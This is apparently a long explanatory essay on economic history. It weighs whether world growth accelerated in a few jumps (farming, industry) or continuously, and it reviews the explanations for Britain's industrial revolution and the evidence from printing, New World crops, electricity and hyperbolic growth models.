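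Growth during the industrial revolution was too slow for the test to settle what happened. Growth of 2% a year takes productivity from 1 to 1.20 in ten years if it adds constant amounts and to 1.22 if it compounds. If the measurements are off by about 1%, that gap is just large enough to notice. At 0.2% a year, roughly the English rate in the eighteenth century, the same gap takes a hundred years to open. Philippon himself found that in many countries constant and compounding growth forecast about equally well between 1600 and 1914. He also calculates that statisticians would not have recognised the break of 1830 until about 1850.

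### One jump or several steps?

| Measure | When the pace changes | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| World income per person | After 1820, again after 1870 | Two steps close together, nearly one jump on a long chart |
| World product | Repeatedly from 1500 to 1973 | Uneven ramp |
| World capability index | 1500, 1770, 1870 | Three steps, the last much the largest |
| British income per person | 1663, 1707 (downwards), 1822 | Steps in both directions |
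| British total output | Gradual rise to 1857 | Ramp |
| English productivity from wages | About 1600, then 1810 | Two steps |
| British productivity in constant amounts | About 1650 and 1830 | Two steps, each fading as a percentage |

The shape of the acceleration depends partly on the method used to estimate it, since a model that allows only breaks will show a gradual change as steps, and a smooth curve will make sudden changes look gradual. But none of the British series shows a single jump around 1800, and those that cover earlier centuries show an important change in the seventeenth. Hanson's simpler fit also needed two steps for industry. Britain took over two centuries to go from no productivity growth to income growth of 1% a year.

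An acceleration spread over two centuries may still count as sudden, since England's total output had not doubled in the 250 years before the 1550s. But when earlier growth is close to zero, almost any later growth would count as sudden by that standard. It is safer to say that industry brought a very large acceleration in several stages, most of which would have been hard for people to notice at the time.

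### Parliament and property

The dates help rule out explanations, which was hardly possible for the arrival of humans. In 1989 Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 made growth possible. Parliament, the Crown and the courts now shared power, so the king could no longer seize property or default on his debts at will, and people could invest safely. If this theory is right, growth should begin after 1688, and in countries whose rulers faced similar limits.

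Growth seems to have begun too early for this theory. In the simple model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680, and its growth hardly changed after 1688. The same model leaves a 27% chance that the break came after 1680, so the theory cannot be excluded. Another problem is that Holland had secure property and active markets before England did, yet after a golden age its income per person made no real gains for almost two centuries.

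Other versions fit the dates better. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in 2005 that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them in the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. In this version, growth came before the institutions. In an earlier book, Robert Allen pointed to small farmers who had gained firm rights to their land by the sixteenth century and so had reason to improve it. But much else happened around 1600. Henry VIII had sold off the monasteries' land, printing had made books cheap, and London was growing from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. All of these fit the date, so we can't use it to determine which one mattered.

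### Cheap coal or useful knowledge?

Allen's better-known theory, from 2009, is that eighteenth-century Britain had unusually high wages and unusually cheap coal, so it paid to invent labour-saving, coal-burning machines there and nowhere else. Suppose a spinning machine costs 100 shillings a year to own and run, and saves 150 days of labour. Where a day's work costs a shilling, the machine saves its owner a net 50 shillings a year. Where a day's work costs sixpence, or half a shilling, the owner loses 25. On this theory, other countries would adopt the machines later, once engineers had improved them so much that they paid even where labour was cheap, and this is broadly what happened.

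The weak point of Allen's theory is its account of wages. Hand spinners were mostly women and children, and in 2019 Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that their pay was low and not rising before the machines arrived. Judy Stephenson has argued that the London building wages used in many comparisons are too high because they include the contractor's cut. If hand spinning was cheap, the spinning machine is a poor example for Allen, though his argument about coal and steam still stands. The theory also assumes that Britain had already become richer in the seventeenth century, so it can explain why growth sped up and took the form it did, but not how it began.

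Joel Mokyr instead attributes the acceleration to knowledge. People had made important inventions for thousands of years, but they often didn't know why a technique worked, so they could rarely improve it much. From the seventeenth century, journals, lectures, letters and learned societies made it easier for craftsmen to learn what natural philosophers knew, and the philosophers took more interest in practical problems. On this view, progress should appear in many trades at once, including those that used little coal, and it should continue. It should also appear across north-western Europe, with Britain ahead because it had more skilled mechanics to build other people's inventions.

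The early cotton machines needed almost no science, and they were the most successful inventions of their time. France had as much science as Britain but industrialised later. Bouscasse and colleagues add that nobody can say exactly when a culture of progress should have started to raise output. Because this explanation could fit any date between 1500 and 1800, the date when growth actually began gives it little support.

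The dispute over British growth figures affects which explanation is more plausible. If productivity rose mainly in cotton and iron, as Crafts and Harley think, the evidence favors a theory about the profitability of particular machines. If Temin is right that many industries improved, profits from spinning machines and steam engines can't fully explain the growth, and Mokyr's theory seems more plausible. His theory also better explains why growth continued after the first machines had spread.

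### Fewer children and more schooling

Oded Galor and David Weil offered a different kind of theory in 2000. They wanted one model that would produce thousands of years of stagnation and then escape from it without any outside push. In the model parents divide the time they spend on children between how many they have and how much they educate each one:

number of children = share of time for children / (basic care per child + schooling per child)

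If parents give 30% of their time to children and each child takes 5% in basic care, they have six children. If schooling takes another 5% per child, they have three. Schooling is worth the time only when technology changes quickly, because educated people cope better with new methods. Technology in turn improves faster when there are more people and when they have more schooling.

At first populations are small, progress is slow and nobody pays for schooling. Extra output leads to more people, as Malthus said. But more people have more ideas, so progress gradually speeds up. Eventually output grows faster than population and incomes rise, and for a time parents use the money to have more children. When technology changes fast enough, schooling becomes worthwhile. Parents then have fewer children and educate them more, which speeds progress further, and population growth no longer absorbs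 the gains.

This matches the order of events, in which total output and population sped up first, income per person followed, and smaller families came last. British birth rates began their long fall only in the 1870s. Schooling also came late. In the records that Antràs and Voth cite, 36% of men could not sign their names in 1754–84, and 35% still could not in 1815–44. Smaller, better-educated families can therefore help explain why income per person kept rising in the twentieth century, but they did not start the industrial revolution.

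The theory is much worse at explaining where industrialization began. If more people produce faster progress, China should have industrialized first, since it had some thirty times as many people as Britain in 1800. France also fits badly, because its birth rate was falling by the late eighteenth century, before it had much industry. Galor and Weil could reply that they are describing the world as a whole, and that ideas cross borders. But then their theory predicts that an escape would come sooner or later, without explaining why it came around 1800 or in Britain.

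The trap may also have been weaker than the theory supposes. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes in England raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to make up half its losses. Such a weak response is enough to keep people poor over thousands of years, but modest productivity growth could outpace it for several centuries. As coal replaced land, population growth lowered wages less, so the trap was weakening well before families got smaller.

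### One cause or several?

None of these causes explains both the slow start in the seventeenth century and the faster growth of the nineteenth. Trade, printing and secure farms came early enough to have caused the slow start. Coal and machines explain much of the faster growth, and the growth of knowledge is the best candidate for what sustained it. Several conditions therefore probably had to occur together. Comparisons with other countries support this. Holland had secure property and trade, France had science, and China had coal and a vast population, but none of them industrialised first.

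This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Britain differed from each of those countries in dozens of ways, and many lists of conditions would fit only Britain. People invented farming separately in at least six places, so archaeologists can look for what those places had in common. Nobody can do that for industry, because other countries could copy British methods once they existed. Switzerland industrialised without coal and Japan without a parliament like Britain's, which shows that a country could adopt industry without either, but not whether one could have invented it without them.

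## Inventions and booms that did not raise the long-run growth rate

Hanson does not count writing, printing, electricity or computers as jumps in his history of growth, though most lists of great inventions include them. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that language, writing, and electronic computing and communication did not seem to change the growth rate when they appeared. He suspects that they helped make later accelerations possible but were not enough to cause them.

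An invention or boom may be left off the list of accelerations for one of three reasons. An invention may have made no visible difference to growth. It may have raised output once, after which growth returned to its old rate. Or a whole economy may have grown faster for centuries and then stopped.

### A higher level or a faster rate

Suppose a new crop lets the world support 25% more people, and farmers take a century to adopt it everywhere. During that century, it adds about 0.22 percentage points a year to growth. In a farming economy that was growing 0.08% a year, growth almost quadruples to 0.30%. Once everyone who can use the crop has adopted it, growth falls back to 0.08%, but the world keeps the extra 25%. Economists call this a level effect. With a growth-rate effect, growth would stay at 0.30%.

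| Years since the crop arrived | Output without it | Level effect | Growth-rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 108 | 135 | 135 |
| 200 | 117 | 147 | 183 |
| 500 | 149 | 186 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 222 | 278 | 2,072 |

The history with a level effect and the history with a growth-rate effect are identical for the first hundred years, so nobody alive at the time could tell which one they were in. After a thousand years, the level effect has made the economy 25% larger than it would otherwise have been, while the growth-rate effect has made it more than nine times larger.

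### Writing and the first cities

People in the Middle East were writing by about 3300 BC, and Egypt had kings by 3100 BC. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, the Stanford historian and archaeologist Ian Morris (2022) estimates how much energy people captured per head, including food, fuel and other uses. In his estimates, growth accelerated after the first governments appeared around 3000 BC. DeLong's capability index also starts to rise faster at about that time.

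Kremer's population figures give a different date:

| Period | World population at start and end (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BC | 5 to 7 | 0.03% |
| 4000–3000 BC | 7 to 14 | 0.07% |
| 3000–2000 BC | 14 to 27 | 0.07% |
| 2000–1000 BC | 27 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |

In these estimates, population growth doubles, mostly before the invention of writing, and then stays about the same for two thousand years. This pattern depends on a single guess, that 14 million people were alive in 3000 BC. If there were 10 million, the population grew 0.04% a year in the thousand years before that date and 0.10% a year in the thousand years after, and writing, cities and kings would coincide with a large acceleration.

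Writing and cities may have produced part of the acceleration that Hanson attributes to farming. His sum of exponentials has only one term for the whole farming era, so it can't separate their effects from the effect of farming itself.

Writing is harder to credit with the industrial revolution. *The Growth Groove Game* points out that writing would have had to pass some threshold before it sped up growth, because people had been writing for five thousand years before growth took off. That is possible, since very few people could read until books became cheap, but then printing is the more likely cause.

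### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) found that European cities where printers set up presses before 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more than other cities between 1500 and 1600, after growing no faster in the previous century.

Printers might have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar checked this using distance from Mainz. The recipe for casting metal type was a trade secret, and most early printers were Germans who had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses first. Distance from Mainz had no significant relation to a city's growth before printing, but afterwards nearer cities grew faster. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg shows no such effect. With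 this method, Dittmar estimates that a press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the century, although the margin of error runs from almost nothing to a tripling.

The gain from having a press was concentrated in ports. Among inland cities, it was too small to distinguish from chance. This pattern fits Dittmar's view that printed handbooks on arithmetic and bookkeeping were especially useful to merchants in long-distance trade. However, only 16 of the ports in the comparison had an early press.

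Printing looks like a level effect, a lasting gain rather than a permanent rise in the growth rate. In a simple comparison, the printing cities' lead shrinks from 20 points after one century to 7 after three, partly because of the wars in Germany and the Netherlands. Once Dittmar allows for differences such as initial size, ports and universities, their lead is about 21% in 1600, 30% in 1700 and 35% in 1800, so most of the gain came in the first hundred years.

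The effect was also far too small to show in world totals. The early printing cities for which Dittmar has figures held 3.2 million people in 1500. A 21% advantage amounts to roughly 700,000 extra city dwellers by 1600, in a world of over 500 million people, and many of them had moved from elsewhere. Economists have found no evidence that printing raised the productivity or income of whole countries. Printing may still have mattered later, by spreading the knowledge that Mokyr thinks drove industrialization, but sixteenth-century city growth is not evidence of that.

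### New crops after 1492

Columbus's voyages allowed crops and livestock to spread between the two hemispheres. The voyages first reduced world population, because smallpox, measles and other diseases killed most of the people of the Americas. American crops later increased population, once farmers in Europe, Asia and Africa began growing them.

The potato has the best-measured effect. In eighteenth-century England, a family of five could live on half an acre of potatoes but needed about an acre and a half of grain. *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization* (Nunn and Qian, 2011) compares countries whose soil and climate suited potatoes with countries where they did not, before and after 1700, when the crop began to spread widely. It uses suitability rather than actual planting because a hungry, growing population might have been the reason for planting potatoes. Population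 grew faster in countries with more suitable land, but only after 1700.

They estimate that the potato accounts for 26% of the growth in the Old World's population between 1700 and 1900. Population grew by 0.45% a year and would have grown by 0.33% without potatoes, so by 1900 the Old World had about 27% more people than it would otherwise have had. The crop in the example above is only slightly less productive than the real potato and spreads twice as fast.

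According to What We Owe the Future's *Potatoes a critical review* (2023), the main worry about the link between potatoes and growth is that Europe adopted potatoes but also grew quickly for other reasons. But the link holds in comparisons within continents and within countries. French soldiers from villages well suited to growing potatoes were also about half an inch taller after the crop arrived.

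One would expect the potato to have raised the level of population rather than its growth rate, since an acre can be switched from wheat to potatoes only once. Nunn and Qian say they cannot tell from their results which it did. Their estimate of the potato's effect roughly doubles between 1800 and 1900 and shows no sign of levelling off, but farmers were still adopting the crop. The study ends in 1900 because rising productivity later led to smaller families in richer countries, so population was no longer a good measure of productivity's effects.

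Maize is a clearer case, with the results Malthus would have predicted. In *Of maize and men*, Chen and Kung (2016) attribute a nearly 19% increase in China's population between 1776 and 1910 to maize, or 0.13 percentage points a year, but they find no pronounced effect on wages or urban growth. *Maize and Precolonial Africa* (2018) reports that maize raised population density in Africa and increased the number of people whom traders sold across the Atlantic as slaves, with little evidence of economic growth.

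Still, these crops added 0.1 points or more to annual growth in large regions, which was substantial when world product was growing about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820. They are missing from the list of jumps partly because they spread during the transition to industry, and Hanson's fit includes their contribution in that jump.

### Electricity and computers

Electricity has a stronger claim than printing to have changed the growth rate of a leading economy. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Robert Gordon (2016) estimates that American output per person grew about 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.4% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.8% from 1970 to 2014. Electric motors were replacing steam engines in factories by the 1920s, which fits the timing of the faster growth. After fifty years at the higher rate, Americans were about a third richer than they would have been at 1.8%.

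We cannot attribute all of that one-third increase to electricity, because cars, chemicals, clean water and mass schooling spread in the same decades. The increase was large for one country, but it multiplied growth by only 1.3 and then faded, whereas Hanson's jumps multiplied growth by fifty or more.

The computer's record is weaker. In official American statistics, output per hour grew about 2.8% a year from 1948 to 1973 but only about 1.5% from 1973 to 1995, while companies bought more and more computers. As Dittmar notes, economists found no productivity gains from computers until the mid-1990s. Growth then rose to almost 3% a year as the internet spread, but after about 2004 it fell back to about 1.5% for the next fifteen years. If computers caused all of the extra growth, they raised output per hour by about 13%.

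Growth could still have been slower without these inventions and booms. *The Growth Groove Game* divides changes into a very few that start a new growth mode and many that keep the existing one going. If older sources of growth were running out in the 1970s, computers may have prevented a much deeper slowdown. The same could be true of electricity after 1900. We see only the growth that happened, so an invention that kept the rate from falling looks the same as one that did nothing.

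### Booms that ended

In other cases population, living standards, cities and technology all advanced together. Goldstone (2002) calls these periods "efflorescences" in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*. He thinks economic historians were wrong to describe all economies before modern Europe as stagnant apart from the occasional crisis. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China.

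Morris makes a similar case for the ancient world. He accepts that people in 1500 generally ate no better and were no healthier than people in 4000 BC. But excavated houses and their contents show that other goods became far more plentiful, roughly tripling by his estimate. He puts a typical forager's consumption at $1.10 a day in 1990 prices and an ancient peasant's at about $2. Consumption in Athens in the fourth century BC may have reached $3 to $4.

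The table shows growth rates calculated from some of these estimates. The Chinese and Dutch figures are Maddison's. Morris does not say how long Athenians took to get rich, so the first row uses an assumed period of five centuries, starting from an ordinary peasant's $2.

| Boom | Rise in income per person | Growth per year | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Greece | $2 to about $3.50 a day | 0.11% | Conquest by Macedon, later by Rome |
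| Ancient world to Rome's peak, 1000 BC–AD 175 | Less than 50% | Less than 0.04% | Centuries of decline |
| Song China, about 960–1280 | $450 to $600 a year | 0.09% | Mongol conquest, then no rise until after 1820 |
| Dutch Republic and its rise, 1500–1700 | $761 to $2,130 a year | 0.5% | A fall to $1,838 by 1820 |

The Chinese estimate is especially doubtful. Broadberry and others later found that Chinese incomes were already high early in the Song period and fluctuated instead of climbing. The Dutch boom is much better documented, and it was fast even by the standards of early industrial Britain. But by Maddison's figures the Dutch produced only about 1% of world output in 1700, so their boom barely affected world growth.

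Around the year 1, the Roman and Han Chinese empires were large enough to affect world growth. Each had 60 million people or more, together probably about half of humanity. Kremer's figures show world population growth doubling to 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BC, then falling by almost two-thirds. On the United Nations' higher estimate for the year 1, the surge and the slump were both larger. Of the excluded booms, this one comes closest to counting as a fourth jump. On Kremer's figures, it lasted a thousand years but fewer than two doublings of population, and then it reversed.

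Morris thinks such booms ended because societies came close to the limit of what people could do with farms, animals and human muscle, as Rome did around AD 100, Song China around 1100 and much of Eurasia around 1700. Long trade routes fed their large cities but also carried epidemics. Mass migration, disease, failing states, broken trade routes and changes in climate recurred in the collapses he describes. He estimates that energy capture per person fell after AD 100 and did not return to the Roman level until Song China, a thousand years later. In the Dutch case, incomes stopped rising but did not collapse.

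Morris's evidence is good enough to refute the claim that nothing changed before 1800, but much weaker as a measure of how fast things changed. He says energy capture doubled about every 2,500 years between 10,000 BC and 1800, which would be a 26-fold increase, whereas his own income figures only double or triple. His series also follows whichever region was ahead at each date, so it can rise because one empire did well, even if the world as a whole did not.

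### What the records would miss

Suppose population growth in the farming era had doubled worldwide, from 0.08% to 0.16% a year, for 200 years. World population would have ended up 17% larger than otherwise, a difference too small to detect when estimates for the year 1 differ by more than a factor of two. Dates in the series are often centuries apart, so if a plague then removed the gain before the next date, even perfect figures for those dates would not show the speedup.

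Hanson's series has a gap between 750,000 and 10,000 BC, so even a large boom among foragers could be missing from it. The human population could have grown for 3,000 years at the rate farmers later did, become eleven times larger, and then shrunk back to its original size, and the series would still show one smooth line.

A lasting acceleration is much easier to detect, because its effects compound. If growth had doubled to 0.16% and stayed there, population after two thousand years would have been five times larger than at the old rate, and even McEvedy and Jones would almost certainly have noticed the difference. The record since 10,000 BC is therefore good enough to rule out another *permanent* jump on the scale of farming or industry, but not to separate several steps within one of those jumps.

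The three known accelerations are only those large and lasting enough to show up in a very coarse record. Nobody knows how many others began. The Dutch boom is visible mainly because the Dutch kept good accounts, and a boom of the same size in Bronze Age India would probably have left ruins but no records from which to estimate growth. Accelerations may have started fairly often but seldom lasted.

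## The rival view that growth sped up continuously

Hanson's count of three assumes long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. Roodman and several earlier writers instead fit one curve to all of history, with growth speeding up as the economy gets larger. If they are right, there are no separate jumps to count. The rise of farming and the rise of industry would be periods when growth was somewhat faster than an already accelerating trend.

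### One equation for all of history

The idea can be written in one line:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here *y* is the size of the economy or the population, *s* sets the overall pace, and *B* determines how strongly growth depends on size. If *B* is 0, yᴮ is always 1, so the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If *B* is 0.5, it grows about 1.4 times as fast.

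For any *B* above 0, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. The table shows an economy that starts at size 1 and initially grows 1% a year.

| Year | Size if B = 0 | Size if B = 0.5 | Size if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 4 | infinite |
| 190 | 6.7 | 400 | |
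| 200 | 7.4 | infinite | |

With *B* = 1, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take only 100 years in total. With a smaller positive *B*, each doubling is shortened by less, and output still becomes infinite, but later. The time left is always 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate.

Nobody in this debate thinks output will become infinite. Roodman points out, for example, that the equation assumes new ideas spread instantly, while real ones take time to adopt. The equation must therefore fail before the date it gives. But if it holds until shortly before then, growth should be extraordinarily fast for years beforehand, a prediction that can be checked.

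### Why size might speed up growth

Michael Kremer, whose population series Hanson and DeLong used, proposed a mechanism in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, so a larger population produces more ideas. He also assumed that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. For example, any number of farmers can use the same method of rotating crops, even though a field can feed only so many families.

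Suppose 10 million people improve the world's technology by 1% in a century. In a Malthusian economy where land contributes a third of production, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Twenty million people have twice as many ideas, so technology improves by 2% a century and population grows by 6%. The growth rate is proportional to population, which means that *B* is 1.

The result depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Let *P* be population and *A* the level of technology, and suppose that each year's addition to technology is proportional to P × Aᶜ. With land's share at a third, the Malthusian link makes *A* proportional to the cube root of *P*, so

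B = 1 + (c − 1)/3

In the example, *c* is 1 and *B* is 1. If each idea adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, *c* is 0 and *B* is 2/3, so growth still accelerates. The acceleration disappears only when *c* falls to −2. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much harder ideas have become to find in the United States since 1930, and Roodman converts their result to a *c* of −2.1, slightly below that threshold. Kremer's mechanism therefore does not guarantee acceleration, although a figure from modern laboratories probably does not apply to Bronze Age farmers.

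Growth accelerates more easily if output is also invested in tools, skills and research. Roodman's simple example starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and one unit of output. Each generation invests enough to increase every input by the number of units the economy currently produces. Doubling all the ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again. The last row continues his example by one generation.

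| Generation | Output if technology never improves | Output if technology grows like the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 36 |
| Third | 8 | 1,764 |

Roodman makes the best theoretical argument for the continuous view. He argues that standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If output can be invested in improving technology, as it is in building factories, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either declines or grows faster and faster.

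Feedback of this kind can also produce an industrial revolution that looks sudden, without any change in the underlying rules. Roodman showed this by simulating an economy that barely grows for many centuries and then takes off around 1800. When he started it with 0.3% less technology, capital and skill, it never took off. He chose the starting values to get the right date, so the simulation isn't evidence that history went this way.

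### Five populations cut off by the sea

Kremer also tested his idea with a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas divided humanity into groups that could no longer share ideas. If more people produce faster progress, the largest groups should have advanced furthest by 1500, when ships were reconnecting them.

Larger regions mostly had denser populations and more advanced technology. By Kremer's figures, Europe, Asia and Africa together had about 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania, which was much smaller, had some of the simplest technology anywhere. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the population had died out thousands of years earlier.

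Five cases that differ in many ways are weak evidence, though. People had reached the Americas only a few thousand years before the seas rose. Australia is mostly dry and had few plants or animals suited to farming. Tasmania may also have been more densely populated than Australia, in which case the order does not hold for density. The comparison supports the view that isolation and small populations slow progress, but it covers only one date, so it cannot show that growth within any region kept accelerating.

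### Doomsday and its successors

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and published the result in *Science*. Their curve, with *B* close to 1, reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They probably chose the exact day as a joke, but the equation described the past well.

The forecast failed almost at once. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. When *B* is 1, population is inversely proportional to the time left until the model's population becomes infinite, which implies more than 20 billion people by 2019. The actual population was 7.6 billion.

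Kremer used much the same data but a better method. He tested whether the population at each date predicted growth up to the next, rather than fitting a curve to the population figures. For the period up to 1960, he estimated *B* at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. This is good evidence that growth was not constant, but poor evidence against jumps. His series includes the industrial acceleration, when population and its growth rate were both far higher than before, so a step upwards in the growth rate would also have produced a positive *B*.

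Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted similar curves to population, share prices and world product. They got their world product series from Hanson, who had it from DeLong, so both sides of the debate used the same numbers. Their simplest fit to population implies a *B* of about 0.5 and reaches infinity in 2078. They considered the date from such fits unreliable and added oscillations that get faster as the critical date approaches. With these, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years.

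That margin seems too small, since it depends on oscillations the authors detected in a short and noisy series. Their response to the slowdown in population growth is also unconvincing. They take the peak around 1970 as a sign that the world has already begun to move into a new regime. They may be right, but then both accelerating and slowing growth support their theory, and it is hard to see what would count against it.

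### Adding chance to the curve

Most earlier authors fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman made chance part of the growth process. In his model, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards. He adapted the mathematics from models of share prices.

He fitted the model to 35 estimates of world product between 10,000 BC and 2019, using only one per decade after 1950. His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. When he ran the model forward from 10,000 BC with random variation, the median date was 1527, but individual runs varied widely. In a sample of twenty, one economy took off by 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000.

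The model gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output will never explode. This figure assumes the equation is correct and will stay correct, which is by far the most doubtful part of the forecast.

Roodman's statistical test firmly rejects a single constant growth rate for the last twelve thousand years, but nobody in this debate believes there was one. The test does not compare continuous acceleration with two or three steady rates in succession.

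He also checked whether errors in the early data could have produced his result. Lowering all the estimates, with larger changes to older ones, gives a *B* of 0.49 and a date of 2050, while raising them in the same way gives 0.62 and 2043. The result therefore changes little if historians have consistently guessed too high or too low. But these checks shift the estimates for neighbouring dates together, so they do little to test the more serious problem that a single figure, such as the population in the year 1, could be wrong by a factor of two.

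Roodman's published estimates also allow a simple check of the equation. The middle column of the table gives the growth the equation implies, given the size of the world economy at the start of each period, and the last column gives the actual growth in his data.

| Period | Growth implied at the start | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
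| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.2% | 3.6% |

Actual growth was slower than the curve implies before 1700, faster for most of the next three centuries, and slower again since the 1990s. Such long runs of errors in the same direction suggest that the curve has the wrong shape.

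Roodman found the same problem with a stricter test. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he gives this a p-value of about 0.1, meaning that under the model, a result at least this extreme, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten.

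A single result above the 90th percentile is weak evidence against the model. But Roodman reports that output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then included the growth of the preceding decades. Three such results in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This is a significant concession because his model is the best version of the continuous view, and he built it partly to test whether industrial growth could be ordinary noise around a smooth trend.

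### Did growth speed up between farming and industry?

The two views differ most over the period between the spread of farming and about 1500. On Hanson's account, growth was roughly constant during that period. If growth instead sped up continuously, it should have been several times faster in 1400 than in 4000 BC.

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that there is very little evidence that growth sped up continuously. He distrusted the data, and he also ran his own regression on the population figures up to 1700, to leave out the industrial acceleration. His range for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with both constant growth and quite strong acceleration.

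The disagreement becomes more concrete if one draws different curves between Kremer's population figures of 4 million for 10,000 BC and 425 million for 1500.

| | Population in 5000 BC | Population in the year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth (B = 0) | 30 million | 230 million |
| B = 0.55 | 10 million | 77 million |
| B = 1 | 7 million | 29 million |
| Kremer's series | 5 million | 170 million |
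| Published estimates | 5 to 20 million | 170 to 400 million |

Constant growth gives more people in 5000 BC than any published estimate, so growth probably did speed up after the first farms. But both accelerating curves give far too few people in the year 1, and the curve with *B* = 0.55 gives less than half the lowest estimate.

The pattern is clearer when the comparison starts in 5000 BC, after farming had begun to spread. If the population had grown at a constant rate from 5 million at that date to 425 million, it would have reached about 150 million by the year 1, close to Kremer's figure. With *B* = 0.55, it would have reached only 45 million. These numbers fit one acceleration near the start of farming, followed by steady growth, better than smooth acceleration throughout. However, the numbers are poor, and the people who compiled them expected an exponential curve.

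In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the estimates for the year 1 are too uncertain to establish acceleration before 1500. But he thought that discarding them should return us to whatever we believed before looking at them, and that continuous acceleration was the better starting point. It needs fewer adjustable numbers than three exponentials, and the figures since 1500, the only ones Garfinkel considers at all reliable, show growth speeding up over several centuries.

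Christiano also objected that Garfinkel often argued against a version of the theory with almost no randomness. The same objection applies to the table above. A world that grew with *B* = 0.55 but had a few lucky centuries under Rome and Han China could have had 170 million people in the year 1. In Roodman's simulations, the real figures mostly stay between the 40th and 60th percentiles. But a model that permits take-off either before 3000 BC or after AD 5000 can fit almost any history of the farming era, so its fit to the actual history is weak evidence for it.

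Garfinkel did not think the figures since 1500 could settle the matter. A change from one kind of economy to another could take a few centuries and spread unevenly between countries, in which case world growth would also rise gradually. Crops from the Americas raised population in the same period, and he regarded them as something of a fluke. He is probably right that the figures can't settle the matter, since even abrupt regional changes add up to a smooth curve in the world total.

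### Simple equations and complicated histories

Much of the remaining dispute concerns how far to trust economic historians. Garfinkel leans towards the view that growth changed phase around the industrial revolution, partly because most prominent economic historians think so and partly because coal eased the limits that land had placed on farming economies. He also notes that growth rates differ widely between countries for reasons unrelated to size. South Korea's economy has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's because their institutions differ.

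He illustrates his doubts by imagining the world of 10,000 BC with the technology and customs of that time but today's population. On a version of Kremer's theory in which ideas get slightly harder to find, these hunters and gatherers would soon innovate much faster than people do now. That is hard to believe, because without writing, trade or schools, most of their ideas would never reach anyone who could use them.

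Roodman replies that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, because these also affect how much people produce from given resources. More people can mean more societies trying out different arrangements and copying those that work. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate as inventions do. This seems right, since a country can lose good courts or an honest government within a generation but seldom loses technical knowledge such as how to make steel.

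Christiano thought that the historians' explanations might even support the continuous view. If seven different things raised growth, and each changed at its own time, growth would rise smoothly. A jump would require them all to change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries and probably helped to cause one another. Robert Allen's account of wages and coal in Britain describes causes linked in this way.

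Roodman extends his complaint about Hanson's sum of exponentials to stepped models in general. He knows of no simple equation that determines the economy's next state from its present one and produces episodic growth.

Garfinkel points to models that do produce a phase change, such as those in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is good enough. Most of these models were built to explain a single transition, so they answer Roodman's complaint for industry but not for a whole series of jumps. This limitation matters less if the jumps had little in common. If farming began because the climate steadied and industry because of coal and science, there may be no single equation that explains both.

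Garfinkel did accept one of Roodman's criticisms, that he had often tested whether *B* was 1, as Kremer's theory implies, when any value above 0 means accelerating growth. Evidence against Kremer's exact theory therefore does little to undermine the slower acceleration that Roodman estimates.

### Did any doubling come without warning?

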